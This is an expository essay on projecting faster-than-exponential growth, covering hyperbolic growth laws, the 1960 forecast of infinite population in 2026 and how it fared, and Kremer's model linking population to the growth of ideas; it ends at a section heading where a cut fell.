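# Mechanism and curve shape as grounds for extrapolating faster-than-exponential growth

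## Faster-than-exponential growth and two reasons to project it

A quantity grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage every year, as savings do at a fixed rate of interest. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage itself rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. The human population grew this way for most of recorded history, until about the 1960s. Gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, also grew this way over the very long run. The simplest super-exponential curve, projected forward, reaches infinity at a finite date that is easy to calculate.

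There will never be infinitely many people, so such a projection must eventually fail, but it may still be useful if it holds for a good while first. Forecasters have given two reasons to expect this. The first is that the curve has fitted the past, and the second is that a known mechanism is driving the growth and has not stopped. Sixty-odd years of such forecasts can help show whether the second reason is better than the first, and by how much.

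### The growth law

Let y be the level of the quantity and dy/dt the speed at which it rises. One equation covers most of the cases:

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s · y^B, where s is a constant and B is the scale exponent. If B is zero, the growth rate is always s, so growth is exponential. If B is above zero, the growth rate rises as y increases, which is hyperbolic growth. If B is below zero, the growth rate falls as y increases. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot used a law of this form in *Doomsday* (1960) to forecast an infinite human population in 2026. The notation comes from Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), which fitted a version of the law to GWP.

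Solving it takes only school calculus. Smith and Moore (2004), in *World Population Growth*, a teaching module, have students move all the y's to one side and integrate. The result is easiest to see by watching y^(−B) instead of y. For positive B, the chain rule shows that this falls at the constant speed sB, so it follows a straight line from its starting value:

y^(−B) = y0^(−B) − sBt

Here y0 is the level at time zero. Solving for y gives y = (y0^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B). The straight line hits zero at

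t_c = y0^(−B) / (sB)

and when y^(−B) is zero, y is infinite. That date is the finite-time singularity.

A quantity that starts at 1 and initially grows by 1% a year (s = 0.01) doubles about every 69 years if B = 0. If B = 1, it reaches 2 after 50 years, when it is growing by 2% a year. It reaches 4 after 75 years and 8 after 87.5 years, and becomes infinite at 100 years. If B = 0.55, Roodman's estimate for GWP, it becomes infinite at about 182 years. The table gives the length of each doubling in years.

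| Curve | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Infinite at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = −0.5 | 82.8 | 117.2 | 165.7 | 234.3 | never |
| B = 0 (exponential) | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 | never |
| Double exponential | 52.7 | 34.3 | 25.5 | 20.3 | never |
| B = 0.55 | 57.6 | 39.4 | 26.9 | 18.4 | year 182 |
| B = 1 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 6.3 | year 100 |

In every row with a B, a doubling of the level multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. With B = 1 the factor is a half, so if the first doubling takes 50 years, infinitely many fit into a century (50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 100). The total is finite if the factor is below one (B > 0) and infinite otherwise. The sign of B therefore determines whether there is a singularity, and its size, together with s and the starting level, determines when.

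After the singularity the formula gives meaningless values, such as a level of −2 in year 150 for B = 1. The standard interpretation, given in NYU's *Blow-up* (2026), a set of course notes on differential equations, is that the equation stops describing the real system some time before the singularity. Exponential curves eventually fail too, so this counts less against the hyperbola than it seems to. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper on AI systems that help to build their successors, that a hyperbola may fit for only a short time and still fit over a very large range of levels. In the example with B = 1, a model that breaks down in year 99 has already described a hundredfold rise.

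The double exponential shows that a rising growth rate does not always take the level to infinity in finite time. Its growth rate rises with the logarithm of the level instead of a power of it (in the table, the rate is 1% times one plus the natural logarithm of y). Successive doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and that series has no finite total, so the level stays finite at every date. By year 500 it is absurdly large, about 1 followed by 64 zeros. Roodman notes that an economic model of population and technology that Lee published in 1988 has solutions of this type.

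In a comparison of that row with B = 0.55, the double exponential grows faster for three doublings and stays ahead until about year 163, when both curves stand near 60. Nineteen years later the other curve is infinite. Someone with perfect measurements of the first 160 years would have had little reason to identify that curve as the explosive one. Ord makes the general point that, without an assumption about the form of the equation, measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor exclude a singularity. He gives the example of monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30%. This looks like the beginning of a hyperbola, but if the rate keeps rising in equal steps, the level stays finite at every date.

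### How a feedback loop makes B positive

Exponential growth requires no contact between the things that grow. If two islands each have a population at level 1 that grows by 1% a year, their combined population also grows by 1%. With B = 1, however, the growth rate is proportional to the population, so the combined population of 2 should grow by 2%. Something has to pass between the islands to account for the difference. Roodman, following Von Foerster and colleagues, treats this interaction as the basic reason scale matters: people compete for land and food, which holds growth down, but they also copy each other's inventions.

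A feedback loop is a closed chain of causes in which more of a quantity raises something that in turn raises the quantity's growth. Each step in the chain is a link, and links are useful because researchers can measure them without looking at the curve. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, describes a "virtuous circle" in which more people produce more ideas and those ideas make more people possible.

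Two such links are enough to produce hyperbolic growth, even if neither would alone. Suppose that the population's growth rate is proportional to the level of technology, and technology's growth rate is proportional to the population. If either one were fixed, the other would grow exponentially. When both change, the yearly increases in population and technology are each proportional to population times technology, so they keep a constant ratio, and technology soon becomes roughly proportional to population. Since the population's growth rate is proportional to technology, it also becomes roughly proportional to population, which is B = 1.

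Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, analyze a more general version. In their model, a singularity can appear even when technology would grow more slowly than an exponential at a fixed population. They warn that studying the variables one at a time can miss the acceleration. But a loop does not guarantee a positive B. If new ideas get harder to find quickly enough, the extra people may keep growth going without accelerating it. Whether the loop explodes depends on how strong its links are, which a diagram of the loop does not show.

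Real feedback loops also take time to complete, which the equation ignores. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this delay as decisive. If every circuit of the loop takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the quantity never becomes infinite, though it can still grow faster than any exponential. A true singularity requires the circuits to shorten towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Any loop that depends on the birth of children has a minimum time, so for human population the infinity was an artefact of the smooth equation, although the acceleration before it may have been real.

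Deriving the law from a mechanism can reveal limits that a curve fit alone would hide. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) models a population whose productivity per head rises with its size, and simplifies the algebra by assuming that this effect is small. The simplified equation has a hyperbolic solution close to its singularity, but the population there is large and, as the paper acknowledges, the assumption no longer holds. While the assumption does hold, growth in the model is nearly exponential, so the derivation is least reliable where the hyperbolic curve appears.

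### Steady growth needs a cause too

Economists who study long-run growth have good reasons not to treat exponential growth as the default and put the whole burden of proof on anyone who projects something faster. Constant exponential growth requires B to be exactly zero. Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, observes that no real data could reject a sufficiently small departure from zero, although any departure, however small, completely changes the long-run outcome. With B = 0.01, the quantity in the worked example reaches 2.73 after a century, against 2.72 for the exponential. No historical series could tell these two curves apart, but the one with B = 0.01 becomes infinite in year 10,000, while the exponential always stays finite.

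Jones (1998), in *Population and Ideas*, proposes a biological reason for B to stay at zero, which is that people reproduce in proportion to their number. In another paper, Jones connects this to living standards. Ideas raise everyone's income, researchers produce ideas, and the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population in the long run, so steady population growth leads to steady income growth.

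This attractive argument fits the historical record poorly. Growiec quotes the economist Robert Solow, who doubted the biological premise because fertility in rich societies is "surely a social phenomenon" and probably depends on population size. Roodman points out that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at an average of about 1.7% a year. If population growth were the source of that steady growth, we would expect a fourfold fall to have some visible effect. Jones could reply that the share of people doing research rose in the meantime, which would delay the effect. Roodman also examines models in which every input to production, including technology and population, responds to output. Steady growth almost never occurs in them. It appears when the modeller assumes it, usually by having an input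 grow at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model.

Neither exponential nor hyperbolic growth is the default, so projecting either one requires a reason. Growiec's theorem covers any smooth pattern of growth that a modeller fixes in advance, so a hyperbola with one constant B needs its own fine-tuning.

### Shape and mechanism

Shape-based, or phenomenological, extrapolation projects a curve because it fitted the past, without a tested account of its cause. Mechanism-based extrapolation projects a curve because an identified feedback loop produces it and someone has shown that the loop's links still hold. Most forecasts fall between these extremes. For instance, Von Foerster and colleagues had a theory of why human population growth should speed up as the population grows, but they also remarked that their formula described the population record adequately without that theory.

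A good fit makes curve shape alone look like stronger evidence than it is. Hüsler and Sornette fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic-type curve to atmospheric carbon dioxide for 1850 to 1954 and again for 1959 to 2009. The two curves fitted about equally well within each period. The sign of acceleration was that the fitted exponential rate more than doubled from the first period to the second. Hüsler and Sornette concede that a change in data source complicates this comparison, since the early data come from ice cores and the later data from air samples.

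Adding the word "feedback" to a fitted curve provides little evidence of a mechanism. *Bubble, Critical Zone and the Crash of Royal Ahold* fits a hyperbolic law to the sales of a supermarket group and interprets the positive exponent as positive feedback of sales on their own growth. That may be true of the company, but a positive exponent is only another description of a curve that speeds up. A claim about mechanism has to involve some fact that could have been different even if the curve were the same. The same paper notes that the starting conditions determine the date of the singularity. In the B = 1 example, starting at 2 instead of 1, with s unchanged, cuts the time to the singularity from 100 years to 50.

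Some researchers treat the singularity as a warning that the system will change its behaviour. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the critical date for both population and economic output at 2052, give or take ten years, and interpret it as an abrupt transition to a new regime. Population growth peaked in 1970, some 80 years before that date, which they take to mean that the transition had already begun. They may be right, but a forecast is hard to disprove if departures from the curve count as evidence for it. The critical date is also not much use for planning if the transition can begin 80 years earlier.

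Sorting the better projections from the worse ones means putting the same questions to each of them:

1. What did the forecasters fit? The choice of quantity matters as much as the choice of curve. Ord's example is the average time between a machine's failures, which goes to infinity when the machine merely becomes perfectly reliable.
2. Which feedback loop did they claim, if any? A usable answer names every link, including the one that closes the circle.
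3. What evidence for the loop is independent of the curve? It might come from separate regions, from experiments or from direct measurement of a single link. A second fit to the same series doesn't count.
4. Does each link still hold? Past strength is not enough, and one broken link stops the loop however strong the others remain.
5. What happened? Where the date has passed or the trend has already bent, one can check whether the loop failed at a link that people were in a position to watch. Where neither has happened yet, the first four answers are all there is to go on.

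## The 1960 forecast of infinite population in 2026

In November 1960, *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department. The title gives the date on which the human population would become infinite if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

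### The fit

People who studied animal populations usually assumed that crowding slows growth. In their standard model, the logistic curve, the growth rate falls steadily as numbers rise, and the population settles at a ceiling. The model suits fruit flies in milk bottles, but the human population passed every ceiling that Raymond Pearl and others predicted for it, as *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* recounts. Von Foerster and colleagues instead let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N, in proportion to N^(1/k). Their 1/k is the scale exponent B.

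They gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, after dropping any that seemed to copy another. They then used least squares, which picks the constants that make the squared errors add up to as little as possible. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99

where τ is the number of years left until 2026.87. They put the uncertainty at 5.50 years either way for the date and at 0.009 for the exponent, 0.990. The root mean square deviation, a measure of the typical error, was about 7%.

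Since B is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, this is almost exactly the B = 1 curve, on which the next doubling always takes half of the time that remains. (The article prints 0.445 of the remaining time, apparently a slip, because its own equation gives 0.50.)

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" claimed that Charlemagne could have used its equation and the population figures of his day to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960, the paper argued, the forecast had to reach only 4% beyond the last observation. That percentage is based on calendar years since the birth of Christ. Under the formula, the population doubles about five times between the birth of Christ and 1958, and infinitely many times between 1958 and 2026.

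The test on past rulers is also generous because it assumes each of them had the equation, which is itself in doubt. Taagepera (2014), in *A world population growth model*, fitted a curve of the same family only to estimates for the years 400 to 1900. The singularity moved to 1980 and the exponent fell to 0.70. That curve gives 4.2 billion people for 1960, when there were about 3.0 billion. Taagepera argues that growth had already begun to fall short of the older pattern after 1900, so anyone who included the later data got a later date. If so, the 1960 formula did well in its first decades partly because its data included the start of a slowdown that the equation could not represent. Taagepera also constructed a second curve that levels off at about 10.2 billion but stays within 0.8% of the first until 1900, so nobody could have chosen between the two from the shape of the record up to then.

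Later estimates of ancient populations also make the 7% look less reliable. The 1960 formula gives 95 million people for the year 1, 187 million for the year 1000 and 362 million for 1500. The averages of published estimates that Taagepera compiled are 214, 281 and 457 million for the same years, and they show no growth between the years 1 and 400. Growth did speed up over the long run, but on these figures one smooth law did not describe two thousand years of it to within a few percent.

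### Coalitions and adequate technology

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" drops the usual assumption because people can communicate. Creatures that cannot communicate well have to compete with each other for food and space. People can form "coalitions", until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition should cope better with hazards and improve living conditions, so the "productivity" of each person, defined as fertility minus mortality, should rise with numbers. As support, the paper mentions the build-up of social organization, the growth of cities and the spread of mass communication.

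This outlines a feedback loop, but "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" measures none of its links. It does not check whether larger or better connected populations had lower death rates or more surviving children. It uses world totals to avoid the effects of migration and local fluctuations, which made the series cleaner but also removed the regional differences that could have tested the idea.

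The loop closes only if better living conditions keep raising population growth. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" comes close to assuming this by definition when it says that productivity "reflects in a sense the living standard of the population". This link later failed because births fell as countries grew richer.

Their forecast also required food production to keep up with population. Population had stayed near their curve through several technological revolutions, so they inferred that people had always developed enough technology to feed themselves. They called this the principle of "adequate technology". Since it had held for over 100 generations, they expected "with considerable confidence" that it would hold for at least three more. The argument is circular, because they inferred the principle from the fit and then used it to justify extending the fit. Even if the principle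 is true, it implies only that people will have enough to eat, which doesn't determine how many children they will have.

Some readers found the fit persuasive in this way. The physicist Keay, in *Future Of The Human Race*, a 1961 newspaper article, called the near-perfect agreement "an encouraging vindication of their hypothesis". Keay noticed that the theory ignored the fifteen to twenty years between a person's birth and the birth of their children, but thought this would postpone doomsday only slightly. Ord's argument about delays, however, implies that such a delay removes the infinity altogether.

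### How seriously the authors meant it

It is unclear how much of this von Foerster and his coauthors believed. The University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek" and notes that von Foerster had performed magic as a young man and that the forecast date, 13 November, was his birthday. The article also contains jokes. For example, von Foerster and his coauthors ran the formula backwards to date a solitary "Adam" to about 200 billion years ago, far earlier than any estimate of the age of the universe. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to the trouble accelerating growth would bring.

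The proposed remedy was a control mechanism, or "peoplo-stat", that would hold the population at a chosen level. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family, perhaps with heavy taxes on larger families. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot thought this would be extraordinarily difficult and would get harder as the gap between births and deaths widened.

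The fit, though, was real statistics, with standard errors and a stated selection of data. The fraction 0.87 of a year does fall in mid-November, but an uncertainty of five and a half years makes choosing a day meaningless. The authors also went beyond a conditional warning when they wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately ten years".

Fertility later fell to slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). There is no evidence that the 1960 article caused the fall, so calling the forecast a warning that worked seems too kind. The article rightly identified the birth rate as what could stop the curve, but its equation had no term for people deciding to have fewer children.

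### The dispute in *Science*

Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the exchange that followed, which ran in *Science* until 1987. The journal printed a first batch of letters in March 1961, with a reply by von Foerster and colleagues, and another batch later that year. Critics called the work ridiculous and absurd, and von Foerster and his colleagues defended it in earnest, according to Head Topics' news summary *Heinz von Foerster 2026 Doomsday Prediction Global Population Growth* (2026). The dispute was partly about method. Demographers projected population from fertility and mortality, while the natural scientists who defended the formula thought that human communication had to be included.

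"'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", another reply, appeared in April 1962. Usually, a projection is what follows from an assumption, and a forecast is a claim about what will happen. The original article contains both. Its subtitle, that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown", is a projection and is mathematically correct. The claim to know the date within about ten years is a forecast, and it needs a reason to believe that population will keep growing as it has.

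The debate then turned to how well the formula had predicted population. In July 1975 James Serrin asked in *Science* whether doomsday was on target. World population had reached 4 billion the year before, above the formula's figure of about 3.5 billion. Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" made the same point in 1987, when the world had about 5 billion people and the formula gave 4.7 billion.

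Sebastian von Hoerner also arrived at 2026, starting from the population of 1972 and taking B to be exactly 1. The calculation used a constant read from a plot of past growth and assumed that growth would keep accelerating according to the same law, so it was not independent support for the forecast. It confirmed that population was still near the curve in 1972 but gave no new evidence about why, or about whether it would stay there.

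### The formula against the record

The table compares the formula with what happened. The population figures for 1960 to 2010 are Taagepera's averages of published estimates, including those of the United Nations (UN), and the figure for 2020 is an average of projections. The figure for 2025 is a projection the UN made in 2002, taken from its *World Population Totals for 1980*, which lists successive UN projections side by side. The growth columns give the average yearly rate over the preceding ten years.

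| Year | Formula (billions) | Population (billions) | Population relative to formula | Growth in formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | +9% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | +12% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | +12% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | +5% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.0 | −13% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | −37% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
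| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.7 (projected) | −71% | 9.3% | 1.2% |
| 2025 | 96 | 7.9 (projected) | −92% | – | – |

Population stayed above the formula's forecast until about 1993, 33 years after the article appeared, based on a straight line between the population estimates for 1990 and 2000. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms, 2010) reports that population was still above the forecast in 1994, but that by 2010 the data no longer supported the model.

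The forecast does less well in the growth columns. Its remarkable claim was that growth would keep speeding up, but averaged over decades it did not. Population grew exponentially, by about 1.9% a year, in the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, and then growth slowed. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted by UA.News, says the growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, only a few years after the article. Umpleby was right in 1987 that population was ahead of the forecast, but that lead had been built up by 1970. During the 1980s the formula required growth of 2.4% a year, and the actual figure was 1.7%.

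A forecaster in 1960 could have done better by assuming that the growth rate of the 1950s would continue. Using the estimates in the table, that assumption gives 3.6 billion people for 1970, 4.4 billion for 1980 and 5.3 billion for 1990, all within about 1.5% of the actual population. The formula missed the same three figures by 5% to 11%. Its further agreement with the data for nearly thirty years was therefore weak evidence for hyperbolic growth, because a plain exponential would have agreed more closely. The exponential was later too high as well, but by 2010 it was about 11% above the true population, while the formula was 59% above it.

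The historian Alan MacEachern, also in UA.News, says that for a time, including the 1970s and 1980s, the formula was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts. It did beat some of them. RPI's *modeling hyperexponential growth* (2018), a set of course slides, contrasts it with a projection from around 1960 in which population levelled off by 1980. The formula also beat the UN's projections of 1951 and 1954, which gave 3.28 and 3.63 billion for 1980. But the UN's 1957 projection, made before the doomsday article came out, was more accurate than the formula for both 1980 and 2000. The UN projected 4.22 and 6.28 billion, the formula gives 3.97 and 6.89 billion, and the UN's later figures are 4.43 and 6.07 billion.

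At the start of 2025, the formula implies growth of about 53% a year. Women of childbearing age make up roughly a quarter of humanity, so even if every one of them had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by only about 25% a year. The formula gives an infinite population on 13 November 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion, close to the 8.19 billion that the United Nations projected in 1980 for 2025. When the UN made that projection, the population was still 12% above the doomsday curve.

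## Kremer's model of population and ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues only outlined a reason for their law of growth. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer derived the same law from two assumptions that economists already used separately. The first, which goes back to Thomas Malthus, is that technology limits how many people the land can support. The second is that a larger population invents more technology.

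### The derivation

Let A be the level of technology, p the population and T the amount of land. Total output is

Y = A · p^α · T^(1−α)

where α lies between zero and one. Land is fixed, so we can choose units in which T equals 1 and drop it. Output per person is then A / p^(1−α), which falls as people crowd onto the same land. Kremer puts land's share, 1 − α, at about a third, partly because landlords under sharecropping contracts usually took less than half of the crop. With that value, doubling the population raises total output by 59% and cuts income per person by 21%.

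The Malthusian assumption is that population rises when income per person is above some level m and falls when it is below. This "subsistence" income need not be the edge of starvation. It is the income at which births and deaths balance, and it can differ between places according to how many children people want. In the simple version of the model, population adjusts instantly, so income is always equal to m:

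A / p^(1−α) = m, and therefore p = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

If 1 − α is one third, population is proportional to the cube of technology, so doubling technology supports eight times as many people, who are no richer than before. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, or three times as fast in this case.

The other half of the loop runs from people to technology. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are:

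growth rate of A = g · p

Here g is research productivity per person. Substituting this into the previous result gives

growth rate of p = g · p / (1−α)

The population growth rate is proportional to population, so the scale exponent B is exactly 1 and the constant s is g/(1−α). This growth is hyperbolic, and its two causes can be investigated separately.

### Why more people should mean faster progress

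If workers made only ordinary goods, it would be odd to assume that the growth of income depends on the total number of workers. Twice as many farmers with twice as much land grow twice as much wheat, but there are also twice as many people to eat it. Ideas are different because they are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others.

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) contrasts the design of a computer disk drive with the ability to add. Someone who can add can be in only one place at a time, and teaching a second person costs as much as teaching the first. A design costs almost nothing to copy. *Paul Romer* (Jones, 2019), a review of that work, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and a little sugar that saves children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. The recipe doesn't become scarcer as more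 parents use it.

Because ideas are nonrival, doubling every input can more than double output. In Romer's example, a firm can double its output of disk drives by adding a second factory and workforce, without designing the drive again. If it also doubles the engineering time and gets a drive that holds 30 megabytes instead of 20, it produces three times as much storage from twice the inputs. An invention costs the same to develop whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so technology depends on the total number of inventors and doesn't have to be divided among the population.

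The equation therefore applies to the whole area in which ideas circulate, not to each country within it. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but used technology invented by at least as many people. Ideas can take any length of time to cross a border, provided they eventually do.

But nonrivalry doesn't imply that population is the right measure of the number of inventors. Romer concludes that the right measure of scale is human capital, meaning people's education and training, and that a large population isn't enough to generate growth. For much of the twentieth century, China and India produced little new technology despite their enormous populations.

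Kremer responds by letting research productivity rise with income. Extra people then add inventors but also make everyone poorer and so less inventive. With land's share at a third, the loss outweighs the gain only if each person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. Even then, population and technology still reinforce each other in the long run. In the model, population grows because technology has already improved enough to support more people, so income stays at m and research productivity does not change. A poor, crowded country may therefore invent little at a given moment without contradicting the claim that the world invents faster as its population grows. This defence works only as long as the Malthusian half of the model does, and it does not cover education rising for some other reason.

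### A worked example

Kremer estimated the slope by regressing population growth on population, using data going back to one million BC. Each additional billion people went with an extra 0.524 percentage points of yearly growth, so s is 0.00524 per billion people. With land's share at a third, g is a third of s, so a billion people improve technology by about 0.17% a year.

His figure for world population in 1800 is 0.9 billion. For B = 1, the time to the singularity is 1/(s · p0), which is 1/(0.00524 × 0.9), or 212 years, so the curve becomes infinite around 2012.

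| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Population in Kremer's data (billions) | Population growth on the curve | Technology growth on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.47% | 0.16% |
| 1850 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 0.62% | 0.21% |
| 1900 | 1.70 | 1.63 | 0.89% | 0.30% |
| 1950 | 3.08 | 2.52 | 1.61% | 0.54% |
| 1990 | 8.66 | 5.33 | 4.54% | 1.51% |

For the first century the curve stays within 5% of the population figures. But income per person on the curve is m in every row, whereas Kremer reports that its actual growth rose from 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century. The simple model is therefore about right on population in 1900 but badly wrong on living standards. Its assumption that all progress goes into supporting more people was already becoming less accurate, and the population figures alone gave little sign of this.

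The predicted date of the singularity also depends on the starting year. The same slope gives 2017 starting from the population of 1900, 2023 from that of 1960, and 2026 from that of 1990. Starting later accounts for how far population has already fallen short of the model, but the calculation still assumes that population will follow the model from then on.

Kremer did not expect an infinite population. In the fuller version of his model, population takes time to respond, so incomes rise as technology accelerates, and higher incomes eventually reduce fertility.

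### When ideas get harder to find

The simple equation for technology has a problem of its own. World population doubled between 1950 and 1990, so technology should have been improving twice as fast by the end of that period. Productivity growth was flat or falling. Charles Jones had raised this objection in 1992, together with a more general research equation, and Kremer adopted it:

dA/dt = g · p^ψ · A^φ

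The exponent ψ describes how research output responds to the number of people. A value above 1 means that each person invents more when the population is larger, perhaps because cities bring specialists together, as the economist Simon Kuznets argued. If people mostly duplicate each other's work, ψ is below 1.

The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects research output. At φ = 1, a fixed number of inventors improves technology by a constant percentage each year. At φ = 0, they add a constant amount each year, so the percentage improvement shrinks as technology grows. Below 0, the amount they add also shrinks as technology improves. Ideas get harder to find whenever φ is below 1, in the sense that sustaining a constant percentage improvement takes more and more inventors.

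To get the scale exponent, divide the equation by A, which gives a growth rate for technology of g · p^ψ / A^(1−φ). The Malthusian half of the model makes A proportional to p^(1−α). Putting that in place of A, and remembering that population's growth rate is a fixed multiple of technology's, gives a growth rate for population proportional to p raised to the power

B = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ)

The table applies this formula with land's share at a third.

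| Case | ψ | φ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inventors add a constant amount | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Each doubling of technology halves that amount | 1 | −1 | 0.33 |
| Break-even | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Fitted to ancient and postwar growth | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Technology accelerates without people | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Growth remains hyperbolic even when φ is well below 1, because population rises much faster than technology. In the second row, technology has to improve by only 26% to support twice as many people. Ideas are then harder to find, since each invention improves technology by only 79% of the percentage it used to, but there are twice as many inventors, so technology grows 1.59 times as fast as before.

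At φ = −2 the two effects cancel and population grows exponentially. Roodman reports that work by Bloom and colleagues on American productivity between 1930 and 2015 implies a φ of about −2.1, which would put B slightly below zero. The comparison is rough, since that work measured professional research effort in one rich country, while Kremer's equation covers the whole population of a farming world. The comparison also depends on land's share. If capital is included in production and land's share is only a tenth, the break-even value of φ drops to −9.

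All of this depends on population responding to technology. Suppose instead that population grows at a fixed rate n for reasons of its own. Technology's growth rate can then be constant only if p^ψ and A^(1−φ) grow equally fast, so for any φ below 1 it settles at

growth rate of A = ψ · n / (1−φ)

This is ordinary exponential growth. The same research equation therefore produces explosive growth when better technology leads to more people, and steady growth when it doesn't. A forecaster who measured only how hard ideas were to find would not know which to expect.

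### Recovering the exponents, and a model without people

Kremer calculates φ and ψ from the two regimes together. For the modern period, he assumes that the steady-growth formula holds and that productivity grows by 2% a year and population by 1%, which requires ψ = 2(1−φ). For the long Malthusian period, he assumes that the population growth rate was proportional to population, so B is 1 and, with land's share at a third, ψ − (1−φ)/3 = 1. Substituting the first equation into the second gives (5/3)(1−φ) = 1, so φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5.

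With these values, doubling technology while population stays the same cuts technology's growth rate by about a third, and doubling the population multiplies research output by 2.3. I would not rely on the exact figures, because they depend on the assumption that a few postwar decades were a steady state. If part of the 2% came from a temporary rise in the share of people doing research, the sustainable rate was lower. If it was 1%, the same algebra gives φ = −1/2 and ψ = 3/2.

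The claim that ψ is at least 1 is more secure. If B was 1 for most of history, then ψ must equal 1 + (1−α)(1−φ), which is below 1 only if φ exceeds 1. So the claim that people matter depends on ruling out values of φ above 1, which makes the last row of the table relevant.

In that row, ψ is zero, so the number of inventors is irrelevant. Technology's growth depends only on its existing level, and population rises with it. With φ = 4, population growth is still exactly proportional to population, because population tracks technology. This case therefore can't be distinguished from Kremer's model using the population record alone, even though people cause the acceleration only in Kremer's model.

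Kremer rules out the rival with evidence about technology. At φ = 4, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the cube of its level. Kremer says technology doubled after the Second World War, which should have made it grow eight times as fast, but nothing like that happened. By the same equation, technology growing by 2% a year would become infinite in less than 17 years. Any φ above 1 makes technology's growth rate rise at an ever faster pace, but the growth rate of income per person certainly did not rise by more than another 1.5 percentage points over the twentieth century.

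Kremer concedes that the historical series cannot rule out a more complicated alternative, in which φ was about 4 until recently and then fell below 1. He considers this less plausible because inventions would have to have become less useful for making further inventions just as systematic science replaced tinkering. This is a judgement, but it seems a reasonable one. Comparing regions that the sea had cut off from one another provides a different kind of evidence, because their population sizes differed over the same period.

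### Boserup, Lee and the missing singularity

Both halves of the loop predate Kremer's 1993 paper. Kuznets in 1960, and later Julian Simon, argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors. In 1965 the economist Ester Boserup proposed another way that population affects technology, arguing that people adopt new methods when their numbers outgrow the old ones. *On Induced Economic Change In Precapitalist Societies* (1982) had already combined Boserup with Malthus in a growth model, in which people respond to diminishing returns both by working harder and by changing how fast their numbers grow.

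Kremer thinks population growth speeds up innovation more by adding inventors than by creating pressure to invent. If need drove invention, he argues, people would try less hard to invent as they got richer, yet incomes and the pace of technological change rose together. This is a good objection for the last few centuries. It is weaker for earlier millennia, which make up most of the record the model is meant to explain, because incomes barely moved then. Both accounts could be true at different times.

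Combining Malthus with an effect of population on technology does not by itself produce a singularity. Ronald Lee's 1988 model, the closest ancestor of Kremer's, also combines the two. In Roodman's account, Lee makes the growth rates of population and technology depend on the logarithms of their levels. Doubling the population then adds a fixed amount to technology's growth rate, whereas in Kremer's simple equation it doubles that rate. The levels in Lee's model therefore follow double exponentials, which have no singularity. Kremer restored the singularity by changing the functional form.

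Kremer says that both sets of assumptions were chosen partly to keep the mathematics tractable. So two economists with similar accounts of population and technology reached opposite conclusions about whether their models go to infinity.

*Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential* (Collins et al., 2013) describes a later variant of Kremer's model in which inventiveness evolves. A larger population produces more mutations, including some that make their carriers more inventive. In Kremer's model, a change of climate that lowers the land's effective productivity also cuts the population, and progress falls back to the pace it had when the population was last that small. In the variant, recovery is faster because the survivors keep their inherited inventiveness. Further evolution matters less as the population grows, because a more inventive person produces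 more ideas but no more mutations. Collins and his co-authors do not specify which trait they mean, so the link from population size to inventiveness remains an unmeasured possibility.

### Jones and the rewards of invention

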